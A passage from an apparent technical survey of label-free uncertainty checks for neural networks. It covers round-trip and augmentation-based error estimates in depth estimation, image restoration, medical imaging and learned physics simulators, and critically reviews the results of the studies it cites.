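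The results are weak because the estimates being compared share the same errors. A poster of a corridor has converging lines and shrinking doors, which networks learn from ordinary photographs to read as depth. These cues look almost the same from a camera a few centimetres to the right. If the poster hangs 3 metres away, the left view might give 8.0 metres, the right view 8.1 and another network 7.8. The estimates agree closely, but all are about 5 metres too far. Mirroring would probably not help, since a mirrored poster still looks like a corridor. The trained classifier's labels mark these errors, so it can learn which kinds of region are often misread.

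Moving the camera can reveal what another prediction can't, as long as the program compares the photographs themselves. When a camera with focal length f moves sideways by B, two real points at distances Z₁ and Z₂ shift relative to each other by about

f × B × |1/Z₁ − 1/Z₂|

Points on a flat poster show no relative shift once the program has corrected for the movement of the poster's plane. In a real corridor, with a focal length of 700 pixels, points at 4 and 8 metres would shift by one pixel relative to each other after the camera moved about 1.1 centimetres. For points at 40 and 50 metres, the camera would have to move 29 centimetres to produce the same shift.

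Karim and colleagues built a system that tests the depth network's reading and the flat-surface reading against a second photograph, and gives no answer if the camera movement is not enough to distinguish them. After one camera movement, the median error in the surface's position fell from 4.35% to 2.98% across the twelve networks, but the result was worse than the original prediction in 9.3% of cases. When the only movement was the 6.3-centimetre gap between two stereo cameras, the system gave no answer in 69.8% of cases.

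Camera movement alone can't distinguish a flat mirror from an opening into a real room, because the reflected scene shifts exactly as the room would. Telling them apart takes another clue, such as the reflection of the person holding the camera. On video of real mirrors without that clue, the system gave no answer in 75.8% of cases. It reported 5.0% of surfaces with an error of more than 10%, compared with 35.3% for the depth networks, and the whole reduction came from the cases where it gave no answer.

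## Restoring images: round trips through a known measurement process

A neural network can recover a sharp photograph from a blurred one (deblurring) or a large photograph from a small one (super-resolution). Developers can often specify exactly how a sharp image becomes a blurred or small one, so the network only has to learn the reverse. A round-trip check can then apply the known process to the network's output and compare the result with the input. Because the return step isn't learned, it has no learned errors that could cancel the network's, as can happen in image matching. But the check can miss mistakes that blurring or shrinking removes.

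### Restore, blur, restore again

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cycle Consistency-based Uncertainty Quantification of Neural Networks in Inverse Imaging Problems*, repeat the round trip several times. Call the blurred photograph x, the known blur M and the restoring network g. The program computes

y₀ = g(x), x₁ = M(y₀), y₁ = g(x₁), x₂ = M(y₁), y₂ = g(x₂)

and so on. It records how far each restored image moves from the one before. The first movement is d₁ = ‖y₁ − y₀‖, where the double bars mean the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. None of this requires the true image y.

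### Bounds from one cycle

The first movement gives an upper bound on the error ‖y₀ − y‖ when two conditions hold. Let C(z) = g(M(z)) be one full cycle, which blurs an image z and then restores it.

The cycle C must return every true image y unchanged, so C(y) = y. It must also bring any two images a and b near y closer together, so that ‖C(a) − C(b)‖ is at most L‖a − b‖, with L below 1. This property is called Lipschitz continuity with constant L.

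Since y₁ = C(y₀) and C(y) = y, the movement splits into two parts:

y₁ − y₀ = [C(y₀) − C(y)] − [y₀ − y]

The second bracket is the error itself. The first is at most L times as long. The difference between the two brackets is longest when they point in opposite directions and shortest when they point the same way, so

(1 − L) × error ≤ d₁ ≤ (1 + L) × error

If L is 0.2 and the restored image moves by 6, the error lies between 5 and 7.5. If L is 0.9, the same movement allows any error from 3.2 to 60. Huang and colleagues approximate L from the cycle's derivative at the true image, which a user doesn't have, so the bounds are mainly a reason to expect movement and error to rise together.

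### Detail that the measurement erases

The condition that every true image comes back unchanged is hard to meet. Suppose the measurement averages two pixels into one, and the true pair is (10, 0). The measurement is 5, and a network that assigns the average to both pixels restores it as (5, 5). Averaging that pair gives 5 again, so the network returns the same pair and the movement is zero, even though the error is √(5² + 5²) = √50, or about 7.1.

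The network receives only the number 5, whether the truth was (10, 0), (5, 5) or (2, 8). It has to give the same answer each time, so it can return at most one of these pairs unchanged. Here are four possible restorations of (10, 0):

| Restored pair | Error | Average of the restored pair | Gap from the measured 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 1) | 1.4 | 6 | 1 |
| (8, 6) | 6.3 | 7 | 2 |
| (5, 5) | 7.1 | 5 | 0 |
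| (0, 10) | 14.1 | 5 | 0 |

The two worst restorations leave no gap, although the best one does. The pair (5, 5) has lost an edge that was in the scene, and (0, 10) has an invented edge that runs the wrong way. The check can't detect either error because neither changes the measurement.

In super-resolution, the measurement loses information at every pixel. If each pixel of the small picture is the average of a 4 × 4 block, the measurement replaces 16 numbers with one. Blurring usually weakens fine detail without erasing it, but a motion blur nine pixels long turns stripes that repeat every nine pixels into flat grey.

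The two conditions also conflict when two true images lie close enough together for the second condition to cover both, because the cycle would have to return each image unchanged and also bring them closer together. The bounds can therefore apply only where no other realistic image lies near the true one. If a network restores a blurred 3 as a sharp 8, and the cycle returns sharp 8s unchanged, the movement is zero even though the digit is wrong.

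### Five quantities from several cycles

Applying the second condition again at each later cycle gives dₙ ≤ Lⁿ⁻¹(1 + L) × error, and a similar lower bound also changes by a constant factor per cycle. Huang and colleagues therefore fit the movements with an exponential curve:

dₙ ≈ ε kⁿ + b

Here k is the factor by which the movement changes from one cycle to the next, ε is an estimate of the error's size, and b allows for a network that keeps altering images it should leave alone. For example, movements of 5, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25 give k = 0.5, ε = 8 and b = 1.

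They fit the same kind of curve to the movements of the blurred images x₁, x₂ and so on, but leave out the first step, ‖x₁ − x‖, because noise in the original photograph affects it directly. This gives five quantities for each photograph: ε and b for the restored images, ε and b for the blurred images, and the size of the first step.

Turning these quantities into a predicted error takes a calibrator, which Huang and colleagues fitted on labelled examples.

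### Predicting the error on blurred photographs

Huang and colleagues tested the method on DeepRFT, a published deblurring network, using street photographs from the GoPro collection and five cycles per image. They added noise of random strength to about 900 blurred photographs and fitted a linear formula that predicts the true error from the five quantities. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

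R² was 0.97 on the photographs used to fit the formula, which had Gaussian noise (small random changes to every pixel). It was 0.81 on about 400 photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. The second figure is more useful because the photographs used for fitting had no noise of that kind.

However, these photographs all came from one scene. The noise ranged from none to severe, and more noise makes restoration worse, so a formula could do well just by estimating the noise level. The first step probably does roughly that, since a blurred version of the restored image contains little of the original's pixel noise. The results don't show whether the five quantities could rank photographs with the same amount of noise. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that error size varies greatly between images and that such a formula may not work for a collection with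 varied subjects.

### Detecting corrupted inputs

Most of their experiments address an easier question, whether an input is corrupted. They labelled a photograph as corrupted if its noise level was at least 0.01, for pixel values from 0 to 1, because the network's outputs looked almost normal below that level. They trained gradient-boosted trees on the five quantities, using about 1,000 acceptable photographs and 1,200 with Gaussian noise. The test photographs came from a scene and blurs that the classifier had not seen.

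For comparison, they trained the same kind of trees on the first step alone. They also trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to recognise corruption from the restored image.

| Detector | Gaussian noise: accuracy | Gaussian noise: AUROC | Salt-and-pepper: accuracy | Salt-and-pepper: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cycle quantities | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| First step only | 0.600 | 0.682 | 0.635 | 1.000 |
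| ResNet-50 | 0.845 | 0.952 | 0.845 | 0.952 |

On Gaussian noise, the cycle classifier and ResNet-50 were about equally accurate, but ResNet-50 ranked the photographs better. The cycle classifier was clearly better only on salt-and-pepper noise (0.980 against 0.845), and there are reasons to treat that result with caution.

ResNet-50's published results are identical to three decimals for both kinds of noise, at every noise level and on every measure. Two separate tests would almost never match this closely, so one set of numbers may be a copying mistake.

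The salt-and-pepper test was also easier. At a level of 0.01, Gaussian noise typically changes a pixel by 0.01. Salt-and-pepper noise at the same nominal level replaces 1% of the pixels, so the typical (root mean square) change is at least 0.05. The first step alone separated the salt-and-pepper photographs from the clean ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000). Its accuracy was low only because its cutoff, chosen on Gaussian noise, did not suit salt-and-pepper noise. The extra cycles helped to rank photographs with Gaussian noise, but for salt-and-pepper noise they seem to have helped only with the cutoff.

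The cycle classifier took about a second to train, compared with about 12 hours for ResNet-50, but it was slower in use. On a 1024 × 1024-pixel face image, three cycles took 0.71 seconds, while ResNet-50 took 0.015 seconds.

A developer can easily make labeled examples for this task by adding noise to clean photographs. But, as with unfamiliar inputs, a method that detects corrupted photographs does not necessarily detect bad restorations.

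### Super-resolution and unfamiliar subjects

For super-resolution, Huang and colleagues used three versions of the Real-ESRGAN network, one each for anime drawings, microscope images and faces. For each version, they trained a classifier to separate clean images of that version's subject from noisy ones. They then tested each classifier on images of the other two subjects to see whether it would flag them as unfamiliar.

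The classifier for the anime version flagged microscope images with 0.971 accuracy and faces with 0.891. Accuracy on unfamiliar subjects was lower for the microscope version (0.743) and the face version (0.809). Each classifier accepted more than 85% of the images its network was meant for. The first step alone did worse. ResNet-50 failed to generalise from noise to new subjects. For the anime version, ResNet-50 flagged the other subjects but also confused clean drawings with noisy ones.

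Impressively, a classifier trained only on noise could recognise a new subject. However, the experiment provides no evidence for the exponential curve, because the program ran only three cycles and a curve with three adjustable constants can normally pass through any three points exactly.

Real-ESRGAN adds fine texture that the small picture doesn't contain, and Huang and colleagues warn that their check may miss invented detail in realistic outputs. They suggest using a human viewer or a trained detector for such cases.

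For artificially stained tissue images, the same group also trained a detector on repeated cycles in which networks had learned both directions (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous Quality and Hallucination Assessment for Virtual Tissue Staining and Digital Pathology*).

The assumed measurement process also has to match the real one. If the program assumes a blur of nine pixels but the camera moved by twelve, re-blurring even a perfect restoration won't reproduce the original photograph. Huang and colleagues propose using the blur from training as an approximation, but they did not test this.

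### Moving the image before measuring it again

In *Equivariant Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Inverse Problems*, Tachella and Pereyra (2023) found a more general form of the two-pixel failure. They studied a related check that adds fresh random noise each time it re-measures the restored image. They show that, for a linear restoring method, if one cycle is a projection (a step that changes nothing when repeated), the check's error estimate is close to zero however large the true error is. Averaging two pixels and copying the average back is a projection.

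One proposed check combines a round trip with test-time augmentation. It shifts or rotates the restored image before measuring it again, and undoes the change afterwards. This works because the measurement removes different detail from the moved image. Suppose the measurement averages pixels 1 and 2, and pixels 3 and 4. If every pixel moves one place to the right, with the last going to the front, the measurement instead averages the original pixels 4 and 1, and pixels 2 and 3.

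| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| True image | (10, 0, 0, 0) |
| Restored image | (5, 5, 0, 0) |
| Restored image after a plain cycle | (5, 5, 0, 0) |
| Restored image, shifted | (0, 5, 5, 0) |
| Measured and restored again | (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) |
| Shifted back | (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) |

The plain cycle does not move the image. With the shift, the image moves by 5, while the true error is 7.1. The shifted cycle can still miss an error. If the true image is (10, 0, 10, 0), the network restores it as (5, 5, 5, 5). Shifting a flat image does not change it, so the movement is zero even though the error is 10.

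The alteration must also affect the cycle's result. Tachella and Pereyra showed this with digits blurred mainly in one direction and a network that treats every position alike. When they shifted the digits, the check underestimated the error as badly as it did with no alteration, because the blur and the network acted the same way on the shifted image. Rotating the digits worked very well, because the blur then ran across them at another angle.

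They tested the method on incomplete measurements of digits, photographs with half their pixels missing, and CT scans made from only 40 angles. For each image they used 100 altered round trips to set a limit on the error, then checked how often the true error stayed within it. A limit meant to hold 90% of the time should hold for about 90% of the test images, and the altered round trips came close to this in all three tasks. The plain version's limits were much too low. Diffusion models, which generate many possible restorations at random, also gave limits that were much too low on the photographs and CT scans.

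This is good evidence about the size of the error across a collection, but not about ranking. Tachella and Pereyra also needed 16 images with known answers per task to choose the angles and shifts.

MRI researchers have varied the measurement process instead of moving the image. *Uncertainty-Guided Physics-Driven Deep Learning Reconstruction via Cyclic Measurement Consistency* (2024) estimates uncertainty from the consistency between different known measurement processes and uses it to guide training. This improved the reconstructed images, but the improvement does not show that greater inconsistency means greater error.

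### A test on maps of dark matter

*Self-Supervised Conformal Prediction with Equivariant Bootstrapping for Image Uncertainty Quantification* (Aldridge, Liaudat and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to maps of dark matter, which astronomers infer from slight distortions in the shapes of distant galaxies. The test isn't fully independent, because Pereyra is a co-author. The plain round trip failed again, with limits so low that almost no true map fell within them. Altered round trips did better but still needed calibration.

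The plain version failed even though this measurement erases only the map's overall average. A likely reason is that the restoring method smooths the map to suppress noise. Suppose smoothing keeps a share s of a fine pattern with strength a. The error is then (1 − s)a. On the second trip, the pattern starts at strength sa and comes back at s²a, so the movement is only s(1 − s)a. If s is 0.1, the movement is a tenth of the error. The check can therefore miss the loss of detail that the measurement kept but the restoration removed.

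Aldridge and colleagues calibrated their limits without any true maps. They used Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the error from the measurements alone. For m measurements with independent noise of standard deviation σ, the estimated mean squared error is

gap² / m − σ² + 2σ² × sensitivity / m

The gap is the distance between the actual measurements and the re-measured restoration. The sensitivity is the sum of how much each re-measured value rises when the matching actual measurement rises by one unit. A restoration that copies all the noise has a gap of zero, so it would look perfect on a simple round-trip check. Its sensitivity is m, so the formula gives −σ² + 2σ² = σ², which is correct.

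After this calibration, the limits held about as often as intended on 1,000 simulated maps. The formula estimates the error only after the known process has acted on it, so the estimate leaves out any error that the process erases. This hardly matters for these maps, but Aldridge and colleagues warn that the formula could badly underestimate the error when a measurement erases more. The simulated maps also had uniform noise, unlike real surveys.

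### Invented detail in medical images

Medical scans are a harder case because a false detail can look like disease or hide it. *Overcoming Measurement Inconsistency in Deep Learning for Linear Inverse Problems* (2020) reported that one MRI network reproduced its measurements very closely but did not necessarily restore the images well.

Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGen*, deliberately created false details in restored images. They degraded 1,450 brain MRI images to resemble scans from a cheap low-field machine, then restored them with a diffusion model that they steered towards wrong anatomy in chosen patches. The false anatomy contradicted the measurement in one set of images and was constrained to agree with it in the other.

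| Restored patches | Mean squared error in the measurement | Mean squared error in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary restoration | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| False detail that contradicts the measurement | 0.039 | 0.058 |
| False detail that agrees with the measurement | 0.003 | 0.041 |

A check on the measurement would easily detect the contradictory details. It would score the other false details better than the ordinary restoration, although their error in the image is almost twice as large. Two experts could tell the altered images from ordinary restorations only 50.5% of the time, about chance. Kim and colleagues selected the examples to have these properties, so the table shows that such errors can occur but not how often they do.

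Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, calculate how large such errors must be in the worst case for a given measurement. They look for the two realistic images that fit the measurement and are furthest apart. For example, if an image has two pixels that range from 0 to 10, and the measurement gives their average as 5, those two images are (10, 0) and (0, 10), which are 14.1 apart. Any single answer must be at least half that distance, 7.1, from one of them, so no network can guarantee a smaller error from that measurement. The cautious answer (5, 5) is exactly 7.1 from both.

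They also prove that if a restoration is realistic and fits its measurement, a false detail in it can't be larger than the greatest such distance over all measurements. This distance could warn a user even when the round trip closes perfectly, because a large value means that very different images would fit equally well, though it doesn't show whether the network produced the wrong one. Calculating it also requires a collection of realistic images that covers what might be scanned, and an unusual tumour may be missing from that collection.

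Trained detectors are the other option. Kim and colleagues used their artificial errors to train detectors that don't need the true image when they are used, and report that these also worked on real restoration failures. *CHEM* (Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues, 2025) marks the regions of an image where a network is prone to invent detail, using a calibrated range for features at different scales. Such methods can learn from true images which details a network tends to invent, including details that leave the measurement unchanged.

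## Simulating physical systems: predicting forward and then back

A round-trip check on a deblurring network can apply the known blur to the restored image and compare the result with the blurred input. A learned simulator usually has no such fast return step, because the known physics is the slow computation it was built to replace. A round-trip check on a simulator therefore usually requires a network that has learned to predict backward as well.

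Engineers normally simulate a fluid, a plasma or a loaded material by solving equations over many small time steps. A learned simulator is a network trained on the results of such calculations to predict the state a moment later, and it runs much faster. For a longer forecast, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next input, producing a sequence called a rollout. Each prediction adds a small error to those already in its input, so after a while the inputs no longer resemble the true states in the training data.

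On one benchmark of turbulent flow, Scheinker found that the error grew by about 21% per step. At that rate, the error at the tenth step is about 5.6 times the error at the first. This growth makes it easy to overrate a warning signal, because anything that rises with the number of steps will correlate with the error. A useful signal has to predict the error better than the step number does.

### Rotating the material and rotating the answer back

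Uvdal and Mirkhalaf (2024), in *Test-time data augmentation*, applied augmentation variance to a simulator of plastic reinforced with short glass fibres. Their network is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal memory from one step to the next. At each step it takes six numbers for the fibre directions, six for the strain (how much the material is stretched or sheared) and one for the fraction of the volume that is fibre. It returns the six components of the stress, the internal force per unit of area.

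The alteration is a random rotation in three dimensions. Fibres make the material stiffer in some directions than in others, so the program has to turn the fibres and the strain together. It then turns the predicted stress back:

σᵢ = Rᵀ f(R a Rᵀ, v, R ε Rᵀ) R

Here R is the rotation, f the network, a the fibre directions, v the fibre share and ε the strain. The physics doesn't depend on which way the axes point, so a perfect network would give the same σᵢ for every rotation. Rotating the values and back introduced rounding errors of only about 10⁻¹⁴, so the differences came from the network.

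Over 100,000 rotations of the test data, single predictions had an average relative error of 0.0435. Averaging 200 of them reduced this to 0.0356. The unrotated predictions happened to be unusually good, with an error of 0.0382, so averaging improved on them by about 7%. Averaging all 100,000 gave 0.0358, no better than averaging 200. Averaging therefore could not remove about four fifths of the error. This error is shared across rotations, so the spread of the predictions cannot reveal it.

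The spread still followed the error to some extent. Uvdal and Mirkhalaf averaged the standard deviation and the absolute error over 26 test simulations at each time step, and found a correlation of 0.73 between the two series. Averaging removes the differences between simulations, so this correlation shows when the network tends to be wrong but cannot show which simulations it gets wrong. Both series may also change together only because loading proceeds, and the study does not compare the spread with a predictor that uses only the time step. For individual simulations and stress components, the correlation was 0.63.

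The correlation rose to 0.95 when they divided both the error and the spread by the predicted stress. They take this as evidence of a reliable uncertainty estimate, but dividing two series by the same changing number can create a correlation where none existed. In this invented example, the error and the spread are unrelated:

| Predicted stress | Error | Spread | Error / stress | Spread / stress |
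|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 3 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The correlation between the error and spread columns is exactly zero. The correlation between the last two columns is above 0.99, because both ratios are large when the stress is small. Some of the 0.95 may reflect a real relationship, but 0.63 is the better guide for someone judging a single simulation. Uvdal and Mirkhalaf acknowledge that they did not compare their signal with other uncertainty methods and that the correlation may not hold for other networks.

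Predictions can also vary little under rotation simply because the network has learned the symmetry. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) studied networks that sharpen coarse pictures of turbulent flow, and found that their inconsistency under rotation fell as the training set grew, with or without deliberately rotated examples. Some simulators have the symmetry built in. *Exact SO(3)-Equivariant Isotropic Kernels for Rotation-Robust Neural Dynamics* (2026) tested two such designs under 1,000 random rotations, and their predictions agreed to within numerical precision. The variance over rotations is effectively zero for these simulators, whether the forecast is good or bad.

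### One network for both directions of time

Scheinker proposed a round-trip check for simulated plasma in *Bidirectional Autoregressive Latent Diffusion for Forward and Inverse Magnetohydrodynamics* (June 2026) and tested it much more thoroughly in August.

The plasma is an electrically conducting fluid that moves under its own magnetic field. Its state consists of six fields (density, pressure, and two components each of velocity and magnetic field) on a grid of 512 × 512 points. A first network compresses each field by a factor of 256, and the simulator works on the compressed version. The simulator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages until a plausible next state remains. It takes as input a flag that sets the direction of time and the two most recent states, since one state doesn't show how fast the plasma is changing.

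To check a forecast of i steps, the program runs the model i steps forward, flips the flag, and runs it i steps back from the last two predicted states. The discrepancy C is the mean squared difference between the two states the model returns to and the two known states it started from. A diffusion model can give a different answer for each draw of noise, so Scheinker uses a version of the sampling procedure that adds no new randomness along the way.

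Training includes steps in both directions but no penalty for failing to return to the start. As in image matching, such a penalty would make a small discrepancy weaker evidence that the prediction is reliable.

The June paper suggests choosing a tolerance and trusting the forecast up to the largest number of steps at which C stays within it. The backward prediction can start anywhere along a long rollout, and the program can compare it with any earlier pair of states that the user trusts. As support, the paper reports that C and the true error rose together as the rollout got longer, but a simple count of the steps would also have risen with the error.

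### A limit on the hidden error

The August paper gives a condition under which a small discrepancy implies a small error:

√E ≤ √2 μ⁻ⁱ (√C + δ)

E is the mean squared error of the forecast after i steps, which the user wants to know, and C is the discrepancy, which the user can compute. The other two symbols describe the backward model. δ is its own error, meaning how far it ends up from the real start after running i steps back from the true final states. μ is the smallest factor by which one backward step can multiply the distance between two different states. If μ is 0.9, two states that are 1 apart will be at least 0.9 apart after a step back.

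For the proof, imagine running the backward model twice, from the predicted end and from the true end. If those two ends are a distance P apart, then after i steps back the two returned states are at least μⁱP apart. One of them lies √C from the real start and the other lies δ from it, so they can't be further apart than the sum of those distances:

μⁱP ≤ √C + δ

Dividing by μⁱ gives a limit on P. The factor √2 appears because each "end" is a pair of consecutive states, and P² is the average of their two squared errors. The last state's error E can therefore be as large as 2P².

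With invented values of μ = 0.9, √C = 0.05 and δ = 0.02, the limit on √E after 5 steps is 1.41 × 1.69 × 0.07, or about 0.17. After 20 steps with the same discrepancy, the limit is 0.81, because μ⁻ⁱ has grown to 8.2. Lowering μ to 0.5 would raise the 5-step limit to 3.2.

The limit holds only if μ is above zero, so the backward model must not merge distinct states. Suppose every simulation in the training set starts from much the same calm layer of gas. A backward model could learn to return to that layer from almost anywhere. Correct and badly wrong forecasts would then both lead back to the start and pass the check. In that case μ is zero and the formula gives no limit.

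The condition applies to the learned backward model, not to the physics. Friction and heat diffusion bring different starting states to similar end states, which makes it hard for a network to learn the backward mapping and tends to increase δ. A large δ raises the limit and can cause false alarms.

Scheinker explains how to estimate μ and δ beforehand from simulations with known results. But one of the two backward paths in the proof starts from the true end state, which is unknown when making a real forecast, so a user can't confirm that the condition holds for that forecast. Scheinker relies on a calibrator to predict the error, and the formula mainly helps explain when the calibrator should work.

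### Results on simulated plasma

Scheinker trained the model on 500 simulations of 100 steps each and tested it on 50 others. The most informative test compares forecasts of the same length, because differences in the number of steps then can't contribute to the correlation between discrepancy and error. At 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps, the rank correlation across the 50 simulations was between 0.91 and 0.98. This is among the closest links between a label-free signal and measured error in any of the applications so far.

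The calibrator is a curve that uses the logarithm of C to predict the logarithm of the error, with a range around it. Scheinker fitted it on rollouts of the training simulations. For comparison, he fitted a second calibrator the same way using only the number of steps.

| Calibrator uses | Factor that covers 68% of cases | Factor that covers 95% of cases | Errors inside the range meant to hold 95.4% |
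|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 1.41 | 1.92 | 84.3% |
| Round-trip discrepancy | 1.14 | 1.29 | 95.1% |

A factor of 1.14 means that, if the predicted error is 0.0100, the true error lies between about 0.0088 and 0.0114 in 68% of cases. Scheinker also scores each calibrator on the probability it gave to the errors that occurred, and reports a gain of one nat over the step counter. A one-nat gain means that the probability density was about 2.7 times as high on a typical forecast.

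These errors are in the compressed representation, but an operator cares about density or pressure. With a separate calibrator for each physical field, the factor for 68% of cases was between 1.17 and 1.30, and each calibrator beat its step-counting equivalent. The gain was about half as large for the magnetic field as for the other fields.

Setting aside the 20% of predictions with the highest predicted error lowered the average error of the rest by 15%. Setting aside the same number by cutting off the longest rollouts lowered it by 5%.

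The signal is weaker within a single rollout, where the rank correlation between discrepancy and error averaged 0.69, even though both tend to grow with the number of steps, which should raise the correlation. The June paper's tolerance rule relies on this weaker correlation to find the step at which a forecast goes wrong. Further results suggest that C mostly measures how difficult a simulation is as a whole. Adding C's average over the entire rollout to the calibrator, along with the number of steps, gained another 0.26 nats, while adding the shape of its rise over time produced no measurable gain. A user can therefore rely on the signal more when choosing between forecasts than when deciding where to cut one off.

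Calibration also worsened in long rollouts. The miscalibration area is the average gap between how often the stated ranges should contain the true value and how often they do. It was 0.013 over all predictions but reached 0.27 for forecasts of 40 steps or more. The overall figure is low because errors at different depths partly offset each other.

### Five runs that agree about an unfamiliar vortex

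With a diffusion model, the program can also get a label-free signal by running the same forecast from several draws of noise and measuring the spread. This resembles augmentation variance, except that the noise changes instead of the input. On the 50 ordinary test simulations, the spread of five runs had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the error at 20 steps, slightly better than the round trip's 0.97. The spread's calibrator predicted 68% of errors within a factor of 1.09. This method requires five rollouts, compared with two for the round trip.

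The two signals gave opposite results on the Orszag–Tang vortex, a standard plasma test case unlike anything in the training data. After five steps, the vortex had a larger round-trip discrepancy and a smaller spread than any of the 50 ordinary simulations. Someone ranking the forecasts by spread would have trusted the vortex forecast most, although it was wrong.

The five runs come from one network, so they share its errors. The spread measures how much the network's answers vary for a given input, and that variation need not increase when the input is unfamiliar. The round trip requires the network to undo its own forecast, which it failed to do on the vortex.

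However, this test used only one unfamiliar trajectory. Scheinker reports AUROCs of 1.00 and 0.00, but with one unfamiliar case the AUROC is only that case's rank among the 50 others. A vortex no different from the rest would have had about a 2% chance of ranking first, so the alarm was probably not due to chance. The result doesn't show how often the check would flag other unfamiliar flows. Even for the vortex, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.88 at intermediate depths, as the ordinary forecasts also accumulated errors.

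Scheinker did not test an ensemble of separately trained networks on the plasma because that would have required training more networks. He also did not test mirrored or rotated copies of the plasma state, so it is unclear whether augmentation variance would have missed the vortex too.

### When counting the steps works better

The round-trip check predicted error poorly in astrophysics simulations of a turbulent layer where hot, thin gas mixes with cold, dense gas and loses heat as radiation. At a fixed number of steps, the rank correlation between discrepancy and error was 0.11 over 72 simulations. On held-out simulations, the calibrator based on C was 0.78 nats worse than the step counter.

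Scheinker explains this by how much the simulations differ from one another. After removing the general growth with depth, he split the remaining variation in log error into a part b that is constant for each simulation and a part w that fluctuates from step to step. The share of a single reading that reflects the constant part is its reliability:

reliability = b / √(b² + w²)

| System | Reliability of the error | Reliability of the discrepancy | Highest expected correlation |
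|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Radiating gas | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The last column is the product of the other two. Some plasma simulations were consistently harder than others, so a single round trip was enough to identify the harder ones. The gas simulations were all about equally hard, and step-to-step fluctuations obscured the small differences between them.

This is a plausible reason for the low correlation. Scheinker also infers from the match between 0.11 and 0.12 that the underlying difficulty affects discrepancy and error almost identically in both systems, but 72 simulations are too few to support this. Chance alone can shift a correlation by 0.1 or more in a sample that size, so the data would also fit a much weaker link, or none. The plasma correlations also exceeded their supposed maximum of 0.91 at some depths, because the formula assumes that the fluctuations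 in C and in the error are independent, and they are not.

The gas forecasts were also poor in absolute terms. On the benchmark's scale, guessing the average value of a field everywhere scores 1, and lower is better. The model scored 0.59 for a single step, 1.12 over steps 6 to 12 and 2.86 over steps 13 to 30. Nearly all of the long forecasts should be discarded, so a user would have little reason to rank them.

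The opposite case supports the explanation. Scheinker trained the same kind of model on short videos of faces, some of which are far harder to predict than others. Across 150 clips of people not seen in training, the correlation at a fixed number of steps was about 0.8.

### Comparison with a learned variance

LE-PDE-UQ is a simulator with an extra output that estimates the variance at every pixel, which makes it a learned error predictor. Scheinker tested his method on LE-PDE-UQ's own benchmark, a two-dimensional turbulent flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, and compared the results with those published for LE-PDE-UQ. The simulators receive ten steps of the flow and predict the next ten. The table gives the miscalibration area for single pixels and the relative error of the forecasts; lower is better for both.

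| Source of the uncertainty estimate | Miscalibration area | Relative error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ten networks, each with a learned variance | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| One network with a learned variance | 0.058 | 0.211 |
| Round trip combined with the spread of five runs | 0.082 | 0.242 |
| Forward, back and forward again | 0.088 | 0.244 |
| Number of steps only | 0.090 | 0.244 |
| Round trip only | 0.100 | 0.244 |
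| Spread of five runs only | 0.118 | 0.242 |
| Spread of ten networks only | 0.182 | 0.190 |

The learned variance clearly performed best. The round trip alone did worse than even the step counter, partly because it gives a single number for each predicted frame, while the error varies within the frame. The best label-free combination estimated the error's overall size from the round trip and its pattern across pixels from the spread of five runs. Running the model forward again from the returned start also provides a pattern, because the program can compare the two forward predictions pixel by pixel.

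The spread of the five runs was about 14 times smaller than the actual error. Since mean squared error is the sum of the variance and the squared error shared by all the runs, the variance made up only about 0.5% of it, and the rest was shared. Averaging the runs improved accuracy by only 0.6%.

Adding the learned variance to a single LE-PDE-UQ network raised the forecast error from 0.189 to 0.211, whereas a round trip leaves the forecast unchanged. But Scheinker's forecasts were less accurate than that network's with or without the learned variance, so this advantage would matter only if someone could add a backward direction to a better simulator without making it worse. Scheinker has some evidence that this is possible. With only 80 training simulations of the radiating gas, a network trained in both directions had 7% to 10% lower loss in each direction than a network trained in that direction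 alone.

The comparison also doesn't show which signal better ranks forecasts by error, since good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking. At a fixed number of steps, the round trip's rank correlation with the error was between 0.32 and 0.59 on this benchmark, and there is no matching figure for LE-PDE-UQ.

On this benchmark, Scheinker fitted the calibrators on separate, labelled validation simulations. The model's error on new simulations was on average 4.8 times its error on the training simulations, so a calibrator fitted on the training simulations would have greatly underestimated the error on new ones. On the plasma, the training simulations had been good enough for fitting the calibrators.

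### One long step or two short ones

Some simulators accept the length of the time step as an input, which allows a check with no backward model. Shikhman (2026), in *Semigroup Consistency as a Diagnostic for Learned Physics Simulators*, compares one long step with two shorter ones that cover the same time. If G(u, t) is the predicted state a time t after state u, the signal is the size of

G(G(u, s), t) − G(u, s + t)

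divided by the size of G(u, s + t). The two predictions should agree as long as the rules of the system don't change over time and u contains everything that affects the future. A flow driven by a varying outside force would need a modified test.

Shikhman tried this with two network designs on two simple equations, one for the spread of heat and one for a wave that steepens as it moves. Across all tests, the rank correlation between inconsistency and rollout error was 0.635. Within a single combination of equation, design and training method, under familiar conditions, it was only 0.14 to 0.59. Much of the pooled correlation may therefore reflect differences between networks or test conditions. Two networks for the heat equation had the same average inconsistency, 0.093, but rollout errors of 0.585 and 0.956. The one with the larger error had been trained with a penalty on inconsistency,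 which brought no reliable improvement overall.

As Shikhman points out, a simulator can be consistent and still follow the wrong equation. Suppose an object keeps 90% of its excess heat each second, but the simulator has learned 80%. Two one-second steps give 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a single two-second step also gives 0.64, but the correct value is 0.81. A backward model that had learned the correct rate would reveal the error, because it would divide 0.64 by 0.81 and get 0.79 instead of the original 1.

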